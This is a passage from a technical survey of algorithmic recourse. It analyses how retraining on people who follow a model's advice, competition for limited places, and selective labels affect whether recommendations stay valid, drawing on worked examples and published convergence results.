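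The group's later research has turned to other questions. *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse* (Buszydlik, 2024) reviews 127 publications and examines a model that a large Dutch city developed to detect welfare fraud. The thesis also includes interviews with experts, a simulation tool for studying recourse within a decision process, and an algorithm that generates advice for rule-based expert systems, which public authorities often use. It concludes that the practical problem remains "largely uncharted". *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026) includes the 2023 study as a chapter and concludes from it that minimising each person's cost neglects hidden costs to others. The dissertation then develops a way to use counterfactual explanations during training so that the model learns to give more plausible ones.

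*Software and data underlying the publication* (2025) provides the 2023 study's code and results, so repeating the study with realistic outcomes would take little work. The main change would be to calculate each follower's outcome from a causal model instead of assuming success. It would also help to count how many earlier followers each new model rejects, which none of the original measures did.

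Other simulations study competition, where followers can lose their acceptance even if all of them improve. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) found that when places were limited, recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models* (2025) found that repeated model updates tend to raise the standard for acceptance.

### Evidence from deployed systems

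There appears to be no published study of a real system that gave people recourse, retrained on those who followed it and recorded whether they were then accepted. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports no known public dataset of real recourse and adds that the standard example of a bank advising rejected borrowers "does not seem to exist outside of literature". König and colleagues, by contrast, write that organisations widely use counterfactual explanations to guide applicants, but they do not describe a case.

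The closest real practice may be the reason codes that US lenders give when they refuse credit, such as "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit". This code identifies a feature but, unlike a recourse recommendation, does not specify how many cards are too many or how far the balances must fall. People may therefore respond to the same code very differently, and fewer of them would end up just across the decision boundary than the theory assumes. Lenders have issued such codes for years and have records of repeated applications from the same people, which could be a good place to start studying this.

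Laboratory studies would be a difficult substitute. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) noted that research on recourse still lacked evaluations with real users, because these need a realistic situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their lives. Testing performative validity is even harder, since participants would have to make real changes, possibly over years, and then reapply.

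A useful field study would have to link each person's two applications and record the features, the model's score and the decision for both. It would also have to record the advice and what the person did in response. Without a record of the response, a researcher could not distinguish someone who earned a degree because of the advice from someone who was going to earn it anyway.

The study would also need a comparison group, because some people would be accepted on a second attempt without changing anything. If the company gave detailed advice to a randomly chosen half of the rejected applicants and its usual rejection letter to the rest, the difference between the groups would show the effect of the advice.

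The company could isolate the effect of the followers' data by retraining its model twice on the new records, once with the followers and once without them. Both models would reflect changes in the economy or the job market, so a systematic difference between their decisions would come from the followers. The company would have to repeat both trainings with several random seeds to rule out chance differences. It would not have to use either model for real decisions.

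Outcome data is the most expensive to collect. The company needs to know how followers turn out at profiles the original model accepts, including those a retrained model would reject. It could keep admitting a random sample of these people for a while and bear the losses if they do badly. With a threshold of 50% and a true success rate of 45%, it would need about 780 followers for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the 5% significance level. That is feasible for a large lender, but an employer who hires a few dozen programmers a year would need to pool its data with others or wait many years.

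## Repeated retraining: when model and recommendations settle

Performative validity covers a single update, but advice and retraining continue after it. In the invented GitHub example, 70 of 100 applicants with a busy profile are qualified in a year without recommendations. When the company recommends commits, 100 more applicants reach that profile by automating their commits. Now only 80 of 200 are qualified, so the retrained model rejects the profile at the threshold t = 0.5. The company then stops recommending commits, 70 of 100 are qualified again the next year, and the next model accepts the profile. If the company always trains on the latest year, the model alternates between accepting and rejecting the profile indefinitely.

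Keeping all the old records doesn't prevent this. The running totals are 70 of 100, 150 of 300, 230 of 500, 300 of 600, 380 of 800 and 450 of 900. The score approaches 0.5, but the decision still changes every year from the second model on. In both versions, the model rejects nearly everyone who follows the advice and reapplies a year later.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call this loop repeated risk minimisation. If θₖ is the model in round k, the next model is

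θₖ₊₁ minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θₖ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the people who responded to it leaves it unchanged. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people respond. If two models differ by a distance d, the populations they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between populations is the "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average shift in the records of one population that turns it into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The curvature γ is the least rate at which that slope changes as the model moves away from its best value.

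Suppose two models differ by d. Their populations differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβd. The best model for the second population has to move far enough from the best model for the first to cancel this difference, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at least γ. After retraining, the two models are therefore at most

(εβ/γ) · d

apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the model closer to a single stable one. At εβ/γ = 0.5 the remaining distance at least halves each time, and after ten rounds less than 0.1% of it is left. The biased coin described earlier behaves like this. Retraining gives θₖ₊₁ = μ + εθₖ, so with μ = ε = 0.2 and a first forecast of 50%, the later forecasts are 70%, 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%.

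Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest case, the outcome is 1 if the model's forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The GitHub example has the same problem, because a tiny change in the score at t = 0.5 determines whether 100 people fake their profiles or nobody does. Recourse always involves a threshold, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that thresholds can break the sensitivity condition, though they don't have to. If people can change a feature in small steps and all stop at the decision boundary, a small shift of the boundary changes the data only slightly. Large changes come from features that can change only in whole units and from cases where the easiest recommended change switches from one feature to another.

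The theorem also assumes a population without memory, which Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey describes as an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first. But people who earned a degree to follow an earlier recommendation still have the degree after the model is retrained, so the assumption suits a company with new applicants every year better than one that sees the same people again.

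### Advice that spreads through a causal graph

Avasarala and colleagues apply this theory to recourse. In their model the outcome y is a number, such as a measure of creditworthiness, and the score is linear, wᵀx. An action a changes some features directly and others through the causal graph. If the matrix A holds the direct effects of each feature on the others, the total effects are

Gₓ = I + A + A² + …,

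where each further term adds causal paths that are one step longer. The features change by Gₓᵀa and the outcome by G_yᵀa. The recommended action maximises the new score minus the cost aᵀCa/κ, where C is a cost matrix and κ is the intervention strength. A larger κ makes actions cheaper. The solution is

a* = (κ/2) · C⁻¹Gₓw.

In the earlier loan example, the score is income plus five times savings, and each extra unit of income adds 0.3 units of savings. An extra unit of income therefore raises the score by 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, and an extra unit of savings raises it by 5. With κ = 2 and C equal to the identity matrix, the advice is to raise income by 2.5 and savings by 5. A method that ignored the causal link would recommend raising income by only 1.

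The formula for a* does not contain x, so everyone gets the same advice, including people with excellent scores. In recourse as König and colleagues define it, only rejected people receive advice, and the action depends on how far they are from acceptance. An appendix describes a version in which the advice must raise the score by a set amount at the lowest cost, but that amount is also the same for everyone.

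Because the response is proportional to w, its sensitivity is easy to bound. Avasarala and colleagues obtain ε = κΛ/2, with

Λ = ‖C⁻¹‖ · ‖Gₓ‖ · (‖Gₓ‖ + ‖G_y‖),

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With enough data in each round, retraining gets as close as desired to a stable model if

κ < γ/(βΛ).

The stable model then lies within κLΛ/γ of the performatively optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss can change. So convergence is harder to guarantee when actions take little effort or causal chains are long. Real improvement also makes it harder to guarantee, because Λ grows with ‖G_y‖, the effect on the outcome. This is a weakness of the bound and doesn't count against improvement, because if the outcome always changes exactly as the model predicts, followers are compliant and the model doesn't need to change.

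### Why retraining settled on one dataset and not the other

Avasarala and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. One is semi-synthetic, with seven features of loan applicants drawn from a causal model that Karimi and colleagues used earlier. The other describes 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with 23 recorded variables condensed into six. The team retrained the model for up to 100 rounds and averaged the results over 20 random variations of the costs.

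On the loan data, retraining converged quickly for small κ but did not settle at κ = 5, 10 and 15. On the Taiwan data, it settled within a few rounds at every value tested. The theory guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸ on both datasets, a level at which the advice would hardly change anything. The guarantee is so strict because it uses a worst-case value of β for all the data and models that occurred. In a credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, the theorem likewise covered only the smallest sensitivity tested, 0.01, although retraining also converged at some larger ones.

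A version with one feature suggests why the datasets differed. Let x have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, let the outcome be y = x, and let the advice raise the feature by κw/2 without improving the outcome. The score wx has no intercept, so retraining fits a line through the origin. Its slope is the average of x′y divided by the average of x′², where x′ is the feature after the change:

new w = 1 / (1 + (κw/2)²).

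Repeated retraining settles when κ is below 4. At κ = 8, the weight eventually alternates between 0.93 and 0.07. When the weight is high, people change the feature so much that it becomes nearly useless for prediction, so the next model gives it a low weight. People then hardly change it, and it becomes informative again. If the company moves only halfway to the new weight each time, the weight settles at 0.34. Avasarala and colleagues likewise found steadier progress on both datasets when they replaced full retraining with one small gradient step per round.

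If the outcome is y = bx instead, the limit is κ = 4/b, so it depends on the units of the outcome. The Taiwan outcomes are probabilities between 0 and 1, whereas the loan outcomes include the product of income and savings and can be many times larger. The same κ therefore probably stands for much smaller changes in the Taiwan data. (As printed, the formula for the loan outcome also gives people with more income and savings lower scores, presumably because of a sign error.)

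The missing intercept matters even more. Everyone makes the same change, so every data point shifts by the same amount, and a least-squares line with a free intercept would shift with them and keep its slope. The same is true for any number of features, so the failures at κ = 5, 10 and 15 would disappear if the model had an intercept. Real recourse, in which different people make different changes, could be more or less stable.

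In the experiments, the original model's loss increased relative to the stable model's as κ grew, while the stable model's loss stayed close to that of the best model found by random search. Avasarala and colleagues measured gaming by which features the advice changed. When nobody could change savings directly, savings still rose considerably through the features that influence them. They could not measure whether followers were accepted, because their model has no acceptance threshold.

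### What a stable model gives applicants

Once the model is stable, a follower who reaches an accepted profile stays accepted only as long as people respond as before and the threshold doesn't change. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models the loop with a fixed number of places, where the threshold also changes. A simple model may be stable at only one post-recourse share. For example, the weight of 0.34 above is stable if everyone follows the advice, but not if half do. The rule that stability at one positive share implies stability at all of them holds only for models that can take any value at any profile.

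A later update can invalidate recommendations made before the model settles. *Setting the Right Expectations* calls these cases "unfortunate counterfactual events", a term from earlier work by Ferrario and Loi. When retraining converges at a steady rate, the model changes most in the first rounds, so the earliest followers run the greatest risk. Slow actions add to the risk, because a company that retrains every quarter will update its model eight times while an applicant earns a two-year degree.

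Stability also doesn't mean that the advice is worth following. The one-feature example with an intercept shows this when κ = 8 and applicants are accepted at a score of 0 or more. An applicant with x = −1 follows the advice to add 4, which raises their score under the original model to 3. But everyone has added 4, so the retrained intercept is −4 and the applicant's score is −1 again. If the action had raised the true outcome by 1, the retrained intercept would have been −3 and the applicant would have kept that gain of 1, because retraining removes only the part of the gain that came from gaming.

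The model is now stable, and its advice is reliable in the narrow sense that people who add 4 get the score it predicts for them. Applicants with x of at least 0 are accepted if they fake the feature, as they would have been without faking at the start. If they don't fake it, they need an x of at least 4. Altmeyer and colleagues warned that model shifts could change decisions about people who never received recourse, and here honest applicants with x between 0 and 4 permanently lose their acceptance. A stable model can also be bad for the decision-maker. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all models on the data it produces.

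Where one of the two guarantees for causes-only advice holds, followers succeed at the same rate as earlier applicants with the same profile. The optimal retrained model is therefore identical to the original, and remains so in every later round. Individualised ICR with a target r of at least t gives a weaker guarantee, that whatever the original model accepts stays accepted. This holds if the old profile and the action determine the new profile and each round's advice goes to new applicants, because every round then adds only followers with an average success rate of at least r at each profile. The guarantee doesn't cover a profile that only a later model accepts, because its score may depend on one unusually large group of followers.

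### Can a stable signal overcome the feedback?

The convergence theorem requires a weak response to the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle when the response is strong, if the outcome has a part that does not depend on the model. One of the paper's examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The quality of the video matters, but so does the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. In simplified notation, the average outcome for an item x is

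v(x) + φ · hₖ(x),

where v(x) is the stable signal, hₖ(x) the current prediction and φ the strength of the feedback. The platform minimises the squared error plus a penalty δ·h(x)², which pulls predictions towards zero. The update is then

hₖ₊₁(x) = (v(x) + φ · hₖ(x)) / (1 + δ).

The predictions converge if the feedback strength φ lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty δ makes them converge for any φ. The limit is v(x)/(1 + δ − φ), which is the signal v(x) multiplied by a constant.

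Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and video B a signal of 0.5, and the first model wrongly ranks B higher. With φ = 2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit and B stays ranked above A. With δ = 4, the predictions change as follows.

| Round | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
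| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| limit | 0.33 | 0.17 |

By round 4 the model ranks the better video first, but its predicted values remain wrong. The prediction for A settles at 0.33, while the actual average is 1 + 2 × 0.33 = 1.67. Hardt stresses that retraining recovers the ranking but not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for a company that ranks applicants for a fixed number of places, but not for a lender that accepts everyone above a fixed probability of repayment.

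We can calculate the feedback strength φ from three successive models. For A, the first change is 0.20 and the second is 0.08. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.4, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 5 gives φ = 2. A company whose data fit this pattern could therefore measure its own influence after two retrainings.

Recourse generally doesn't fit Hardt's conditions. They allow the model to change how common each profile is in any way, as long as no profile disappears, but the average outcome at a profile may depend on the model only through a linear term. A more general version also lets predictions at other profiles contribute linearly. When people change their features, a different group arrives at the profile, and whether they arrive depends on a yes-or-no decision. In the GitHub example, the success rate at the busy profile is 0.7 if the model rejects it and 0.4 if the model accepts it,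 and a linear term can't produce this jump.

The penalty doesn't help there either. With δ = 0.1, the score alternates between 0.64 and 0.36, so the decision alternates between acceptance and rejection. With δ = 0.5, the score in an honest year is 0.7/1.5 = 0.47, so the model rejects the profile every year. The loop settles, but only because the penalty pushes the score of a group that is 70% qualified below the threshold.

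The theorem applies to the causes-only advice just described, where the whole score is stable signal and φ is 0, but it adds nothing in that case. Retraining on followers may often shift a model's weight gradually from fakeable features to real causes, but Hardt's result does not prove this for recourse.

### Models too simple for the data

Changing how common each profile is does not change the optimal predictor. Hardt's proof uses the same fact, and its version for linear models assumes that the best prediction is linear in the features. If the true relation is curved, the best-fitting straight line depends on how common each profile is.

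Suppose that 20% of applicants with no training are qualified, 60% of those with one year of training and 70% of those with two. The company has 200 records for each group and fits a straight line, which gives scores of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. At t = 0.5 it accepts people with one or two years. Then 300 followers complete two years of training, perhaps because ICR had a target of 0.7, and 70% of them become qualified, the same share as in the old records. A line fitted to all 900 records gives scores of 0.26, 0.49 and 0.72, so the retrained model rejects everyone with one year of training, even though 60% of them are qualified.

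Nobody gamed the model, and the success rate at every profile is the same as before. The line moved down because the retraining data included more records at two years, where its scores had been too high, and a line cannot change its score at one point without changing others. A model with a separate score for each number of years would not have changed. Before blaming the followers, the company can detect this problem by comparing scores with actual success rates at each profile. In practice many lenders use simple models because they are easy to explain, and with many features and few records a fully flexible model would be unreliable.

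### When the company sees outcomes only for accepted people

All these loops assume that the company learns whether each applicant was qualified, including those it rejected. With selective labels, it learns this only for the applicants it accepts. The alternation in the GitHub example then ends after the year of the fakers, because the model rejects applicants with busy profiles and the company never finds out that 70% of them are qualified again. The model looks stable on the data the company has, although retraining on complete data would change it immediately.

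This can happen even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. In an example from Valdrighi and colleagues, retraining rejects 90% of a population where everyone qualifies. They propose including rejected applicants in the training data with a range of possible success rates instead of an outcome, then choosing the model that does best under the least favourable rates in those ranges. The ranges come from accepted people with similar features. Suppose the success rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance, and accepted applicants two units away from a rejected applicant repay 60% of the time. The rejected applicant's probability of repaying is then between 30% and 90%.

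If each round of this robust retraining differs from retraining with complete data by at most c, the model eventually stays within c/(1 − q) of the true stable model, where q = εβ/γ is below 1. At q = 0.5, the errors from successive rounds can add up to 2c. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average width of the ranges soon fell from 1, which means no knowledge, to about 0.1. The robust method ended closer to the stable model than every other method they compared, including training only on accepted people.

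The simulation assumed that the success rate at a profile does not depend on the model, an assumption that fails when followers game the model. From past records of accepted people with busy GitHub profiles, the company would estimate a success rate near 70%, while the rate among followers is 10%. An extension allows the model some influence on the success rate, but the company has to know how large that influence can be, and it cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone.

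A more direct solution is to accept a small random sample of the people whom the model rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues use such a sample in an appendix to estimate how quickly success rates vary between similar applicants. In the GitHub example, though, better data cannot break the cycle as long as the company keeps giving the advice that causes it. The sample would show that 70% of people with busy profiles are qualified, so the next model would accept the profile and the company would recommend commits again.

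## Limited places: when the acceptance threshold rises

The guarantees of König and colleagues assume a fixed threshold t. But a university with a fixed number of places accepts applicants in order of score until the places run out, so the threshold is the score of the last applicant accepted. If other applicants improve too, the threshold rises, and people who followed the advice can be rejected even if it made them better candidates and every feature predicts exactly what it did before.

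Suppose a foundation awards four one-year grants every year and the same ten people always apply. Their scores, which are their true chances of completing a good project, are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The first four win grants, so the cutoff is 0.70. The foundation tells the next three people that they need a score of 0.70, and all three take courses that raise their true chances to that level. A year later, three people score above 0.70 and four score exactly 0.70, with one grant left for those four. If the foundation draws lots, each person who followed the advice has a 25% chance of getting it.

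Retraining does not cause this. Followers with a score of 0.70 succeed as often as the earlier applicant with that score, so retraining leaves the scores unchanged, and all three followers would get in at a fixed threshold of 0.70. The advice was also right for each of them individually, because if only one follower had reached 0.71, that follower would have been sure of the last grant. But if all three aim for a higher score, the cutoff rises too.

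| Score the three followers reach | New cutoff | Grants won by followers | Grants lost by earlier winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 on average | 0.75 on average |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the people who lose their grants include the applicant with a score of 0.90, who was second best of the ten and has not become worse. The foundation gains from the higher target because it can now expect 3.71 good projects from its four winners instead of 3.35. With a target of 0.70, it still expects 3.35, although three people have improved.

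### Newcomers and the queue at the cutoff

Usually, successful applicants leave the pool and new people arrive. *Setting the Right Expectations* simulates this and states that, for the cutoff to stay where it is, the expected number of applicants above the last cutoff must equal the number of places. If there are ten places and four newcomers score above the last cutoff, six places remain for followers. If twelve followers reach the cutoff and stop there, half of them fail.

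The simulation started with 100 people and offered ten places in each of 50 rounds. Between eight and twelve newcomers arrived per round, depending on the setting, and people left only by winning a place. In some versions people either matched the advice exactly or did nothing. In others they moved by a random amount, so they could fall short of the target or pass it. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds. Their main measure, recourse reliability, is the fraction of people who got in among those who acted on the advice and reached the previous cutoff.

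When people matched the advice exactly, the cutoff hardly moved in most settings, but reliability tended to fall in all of them. Reliability was close to zero once people had about a 50% chance or higher of acting on the advice and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, probably because a queue builds up at the cutoff. With ten newcomers and ten places per round, 90 people are always waiting. If each of them can try again every round, nearly all of them soon have a score exactly at the cutoff. At most 10 of the 90, or 11%, can then get in, and newcomers with higher scores go first. An organisation that checked only whether its cutoff had moved would miss this drop in reliability.

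When people moved by random amounts, reliability varied widely from round to round. With eight or nine newcomers per round and a constant willingness to act, the cutoff fell. In the case of eight, it fell because only 492 people compete for 500 places over the 50 rounds. A falling cutoff makes the advice reliable, but people who follow it then do more than they need to.

By the paper's own definition of the difficulty parameter, reliability fell when advice was easier to follow, because more people followed it. The paper's summary instead links low reliability to advice that is harder to follow. The scoring model was trained on randomly generated outcomes, so a higher score had no connection with ability. This matters little here because the queue depends only on how many people reach the cutoff, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of improvement.

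The researchers suggest that organisations should tell people their chance of success if they make the recommended changes by a certain date, which is more honest than giving them only a target. The estimate has to account for its own effect, because quoting a high chance may persuade more people to follow the advice and so lower the chance.

### Choosing whom to advise and how high they should aim

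Jabbari looks for advice that takes the crowding into account from the start. The scoring model f never changes. Selection and advice then proceed in four steps:

1. The organisation accepts the k highest scores out of N, which sets the old cutoff t₀.
2. A policy gives each rejected person x a target score q(x) of at least t₀ and decides whether to recommend any action at all. People who can't reach t₀ within a fixed effort budget B get no recommendation.
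3. Each person who receives a recommendation makes the cheapest change that reaches their target.
4. The organisation ranks everyone again, including the people it accepted before, and sets a new cutoff so that k people get in. It breaks ties at random.

The best policy minimises

C − λV,

where V is the fraction of all initially rejected people who get in at the new cutoff, C is their average cost, and λ is the weight on V. Both averages include people who received no recommendation, and C includes the effort of those who tried and failed.

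To find a good policy, the algorithm must calculate how a small change in the targets moves the cutoff. Acceptance is yes-or-no, so Jabbari replaces it during training with a smooth probability that rises from 0 to 1 around the cutoff. The cutoff is then the value at which these probabilities add up to k. Suppose a change in the targets would add two expected acceptances at the old cutoff, and raising the cutoff by 0.01 removes one. The cutoff must then rise by about 0.02. This calculation, an application of the implicit function theorem, takes into account how much each recommendation reduces everyone else's chances.

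Jabbari calls V "validity", but it is very different from performative validity. V is the acceptance rate among the rejected, and is at most k/(N − k), or 100% if that is lower. With places for 40% of applicants, at most 67% of the rejected can get in, and only if every earlier winner loses their place. Performative validity is a condition on each accepted profile, so with a moving cutoff it fails as soon as one earlier winner with an unchanged profile loses their place. If the same people compete again for the same number of places, performative validity therefore fails whenever V is above zero.

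V also differs from recourse reliability, which counts only people who reached the old cutoff. In the grant example with a target of 0.92, all three followers succeed, so reliability is 100%. V is 50%, because three of the six people who were initially rejected are accepted.

### What anticipating the new cutoff achieves

Jabbari tested the method on four real datasets and two synthetic populations of 6,000 people each. Two of the real datasets, Adult and ACSIncome, concern whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other two, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, concern credit risk. Each experiment ran with five random seeds and two kinds of scoring model, which convert either a linear or a quadratic score to a probability. By default, there were places for 40% of applicants and the effort budget was 0.75, enough to move one numerical feature by three quarters of its standard deviation.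 Jabbari assumes that people who change their profile also gain the qualification that goes with it, so gaming can't explain any of the failures.

Following advice to reach the old cutoff required effort but barely raised acceptance above the level without advice. We should expect this in a large population, because the people accepted earlier all score above the old cutoff and still fill every place, so followers who stop at the cutoff are not accepted.

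Higher targets got more people in, but the cost per successful person rose. On ACSIncome with a quadratic score and λ = 10, raising the effort budget from 0.25 to 1.5 lifted V from 9.6% to 51.4% and the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. The cost per successful person roughly quadrupled, from about 0.5 to 2.2. Since 60% of applicants were rejected at first, a V of 51.4% means that initially rejected applicants took about three quarters of the places. The model lets only rejected applicants act, so the people who lost their places could not respond. Real incumbents would probably defend their places, which would push the cutoff up further.

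Much of that extra effort was unnecessary. At the same budget of 1.5, one common target achieved about the same V with an effort of 0.61. Personal targets reached the highest acceptance rates, but common targets often achieved more for the effort at low and moderate rates. Jabbari suggests overfitting as a possible reason and gives no guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy.

Advising some people not to act was more clearly useful. In one synthetic population, giving the learned targets to everyone who could reach the old cutoff raised the average cost from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised V only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Nearly all the additional effort came from people who still failed.

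In the same synthetic population, with λ = 30, raising the share of places from 20% to 60% increased the proportion of all applicants who got in after a rejection from 5.7% to 10.5%. V rose more steeply, from 7.1% to 26.3%, but this overstates the benefit of adding places because V is a share of rejected people, and half as many people were rejected at 60%.

On German Credit, Jabbari kept the recommendations fixed and varied how many people followed them. V was 31.2% with full adoption and 20.9% with half adoption. Half as many followers produced about two thirds as many successes, so each follower's chance of success was about a third higher. The sample is small, with roughly 120 rejected people in each test set, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from competition for limited places.

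The benefits were also uneven. On Adult, with a linear score and λ = 3, the policy raised acceptance by about 23 percentage points among rejected men and 11 among rejected women. Among those who could reach the old cutoff, it recommended action to 84% of the men and 67% of the women. That gap alone is too small to explain a twofold difference in gains. A smaller share of the rejected women may also have been able to reach the cutoff. The objective C − λV does not penalize such disparities because it counts only totals.

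### Learning a target that lasts

Jabbari's method covers a single round, but applicants need time to act and may reapply several rounds later. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) trains a program by trial and error to set targets that should hold for T rounds. One part of the program chooses a target score for all the rejected applicants. Another chooses which features each person should change, and learns to avoid those that are hard to change.

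The simulated process starts with 20 candidates, accepts nine per round and adds ten newcomers. Candidates may fail to make a change, wait before reapplying or give up, and they are more likely to give up if the target is far away or they have already failed several times. The program is rewarded for reliability and for feasibility, the fraction of recently rejected people who reapply in a given round after completing the recommended changes. Without the feasibility term, it could achieve perfect reliability by recommending impossible changes.

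A standard recourse method was only about 40% reliable when it used the last cutoff as the target. The next table compares how feasible recourse remains under three ways of raising reliability to about 95%. The first adds a fixed margin to the last cutoff. The second learns the target but uses a standard method to choose which features to change, and the third learns both.

| Advice holds for | Changes are | Fixed margin | Learned target | Learned target and features |
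|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | easier | 57% | 63% | 71% |
| 1 round | harder | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| 5 rounds | easier | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| 5 rounds | harder | 16% | 22% | 25% |

The learned target does better than a fixed margin partly because it can fall below the current cutoff. In one run the cutoff was 0.63, the learned target was 0.60, and the next cutoff was 0.60. With a fixed margin, people would have aimed above 0.63 for no benefit.

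Ceccon and colleagues also drew candidates from the German Credit data. Aiming at the last cutoff gave 43% reliability and 78% feasibility, while the learned program gave 89% and 40%. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of rejected people who completed the advice and got in, which is 34% with the last cutoff and 36% with the program. The program therefore hardly changed how many people succeeded. With the last cutoff, many completed the advice and were turned away, whereas with the program most never completed it. Reliability leaves out people who worked towards a hard target and fell short, so the 89% figure overstates how much wasted effort the program prevents.

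The training has not been proven to find the best policy, and it needs far more experience than a real selection process can supply. The part that chooses features trained for 23,000 simulated episodes, while a university admits students once a year. The university would have to rely on a simulation or on records of how earlier applicants responded to advice.

### Where a moving cutoff settles

A cutoff that rises each year may eventually stop rising. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, study applicants who know last year's cutoff and weigh the effort required against the value of a place. The organisation keeps its scoring rule and sets each new cutoff to fill the same share of places.

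Without luck in the scores, such applicants make just enough effort to reach last year's cutoff, or none if that effort would outweigh the value of the place. A slight rise in the cutoff can therefore make many people give up at once, and the cutoff may never settle. Luck, such as the choice of exam questions, smooths these responses. When a place is worth 1, a single stable cutoff exists if σ² is above 0.24/α, where σ² is the variance of the luck and α is the smallest curvature of any applicant's effort cost. The yearly cutoffs converge to it if σ² is above 0.48/α, though with a finite number of applicants they keep fluctuating slightly around it.

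The stable cutoff already accounts for everyone's effort, so the number of people who reach it matches the number of places. A recommendation to reach that score is then accurate on average, but following it may take much more effort than before the competition began. Sahoo and Wager cite evidence of such a rise in the United States, where the 75th percentile of maths SAT scores among students accepted at leading colleges went up steadily between 1986 and 2003. Those students weren't following a model's recommendations, so this is evidence of the competition but not that recourse caused it.

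Yang and Zhu show how competition can make the features people can change useless for recourse. In their simulation, applicants have a fixed grade average but can raise their score on the GRE, an admission test with a maximum of 340. The scoring rule favours profiles that resemble the current winners, and rejected applicants raise their test scores in response. They improve quickly over the first 20 rounds, but by round 40 most progress has stopped and further gains on the test help less. In the extreme case, everyone has the maximum test score and the ranking depends only on grades, so the rejected applicants have no recourse left even though they have all improved.

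### Which guarantees survive a capacity limit

ICR's recommendations remain as likely to make someone qualified when the threshold rises, as long as "qualified" refers to a skill and not a rank. If a degree gives someone a 95% chance of becoming qualified, other people's degrees don't reduce that chance. Where the causes-only guarantees hold, the original scores also remain correct after retraining.

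The original acceptance guarantee no longer holds when competition raises the threshold. If followers have a 95% chance of improving, the earlier bound for ICR guarantees that at least 90% of them are accepted at a threshold of 0.5. The guaranteed share falls to 75% at a threshold of 0.8 and to zero at 0.95. ICR with a high target gives a follower more margin than advice that aims only for the old threshold, but this advantage shrinks as more people receive the same advice. Under any method, if F followers compete for k places, at most k/F of them can be accepted.

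Recourse that fails under a fixed threshold can still work when places are limited, because acceptance then depends on an applicant's rank rather than their absolute score. For example, after people have used automated commits to make their GitHub profiles look busy, the retrained model may give busy profiles a lower score. A company that has to fill a fixed number of jobs may still accept people with those profiles if the remaining applicants score even lower.

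An organisation can still guarantee acceptance if it limits how many people receive the guarantee and reserves places for them, but this leaves fewer places for newcomers. Without reserved places, advice can at least direct people away from crowded targets. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) proposes a way to do this that takes into account how many people already have each profile.

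Coordination between organisations can help when only some of them are short of places. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) considers 200 rejected applicants and 15 lenders with 200 places in total. If everyone goes to the lender whose requirements are easiest for them, some lenders run out of places while others have room. In the paper's alternative, a central planner matches applicants to lenders, and welfare is higher when people need less effort. On a credit dataset, the best matching achieved 84% of the welfare that unlimited places would allow. Moving places to the lenders in greatest demand raised this to 100%, and a smaller adjustment reached 95%. However, if there are fewer places than applicants, no matching can give everyone a place.

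## Other ways to keep recommendations valid, and what they cost

Even when places are unlimited, advice to change only causes can be hard to follow, and a company must know which features are causes to give such advice. The company could instead recommend bigger changes than the current model requires, stop using effect variables in its model, or promise to honour its advice after retraining.

### Adding a safety margin

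Advice that takes people only as far as the decision boundary fails if the boundary moves slightly. Methods for robust recourse therefore look for changes that would satisfy every model close to the current one. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced the first of these methods, ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse). It solves

minimise over x′ the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(x′; w + δ) + λ · c(x, x′).

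Here w stands for the model's weights, δ for a change in them, and Δ for the set of changes under which the recommendation should remain valid. The loss ℓ is small when the changed model gives x′ a high score, and λ determines how much the cost c counts. The algorithm alternates between finding the change in the weights that most harms the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to compensate. Upadhyay and colleagues keep Δ small because they expect organisations that retrain regularly to change their models only a little each time.

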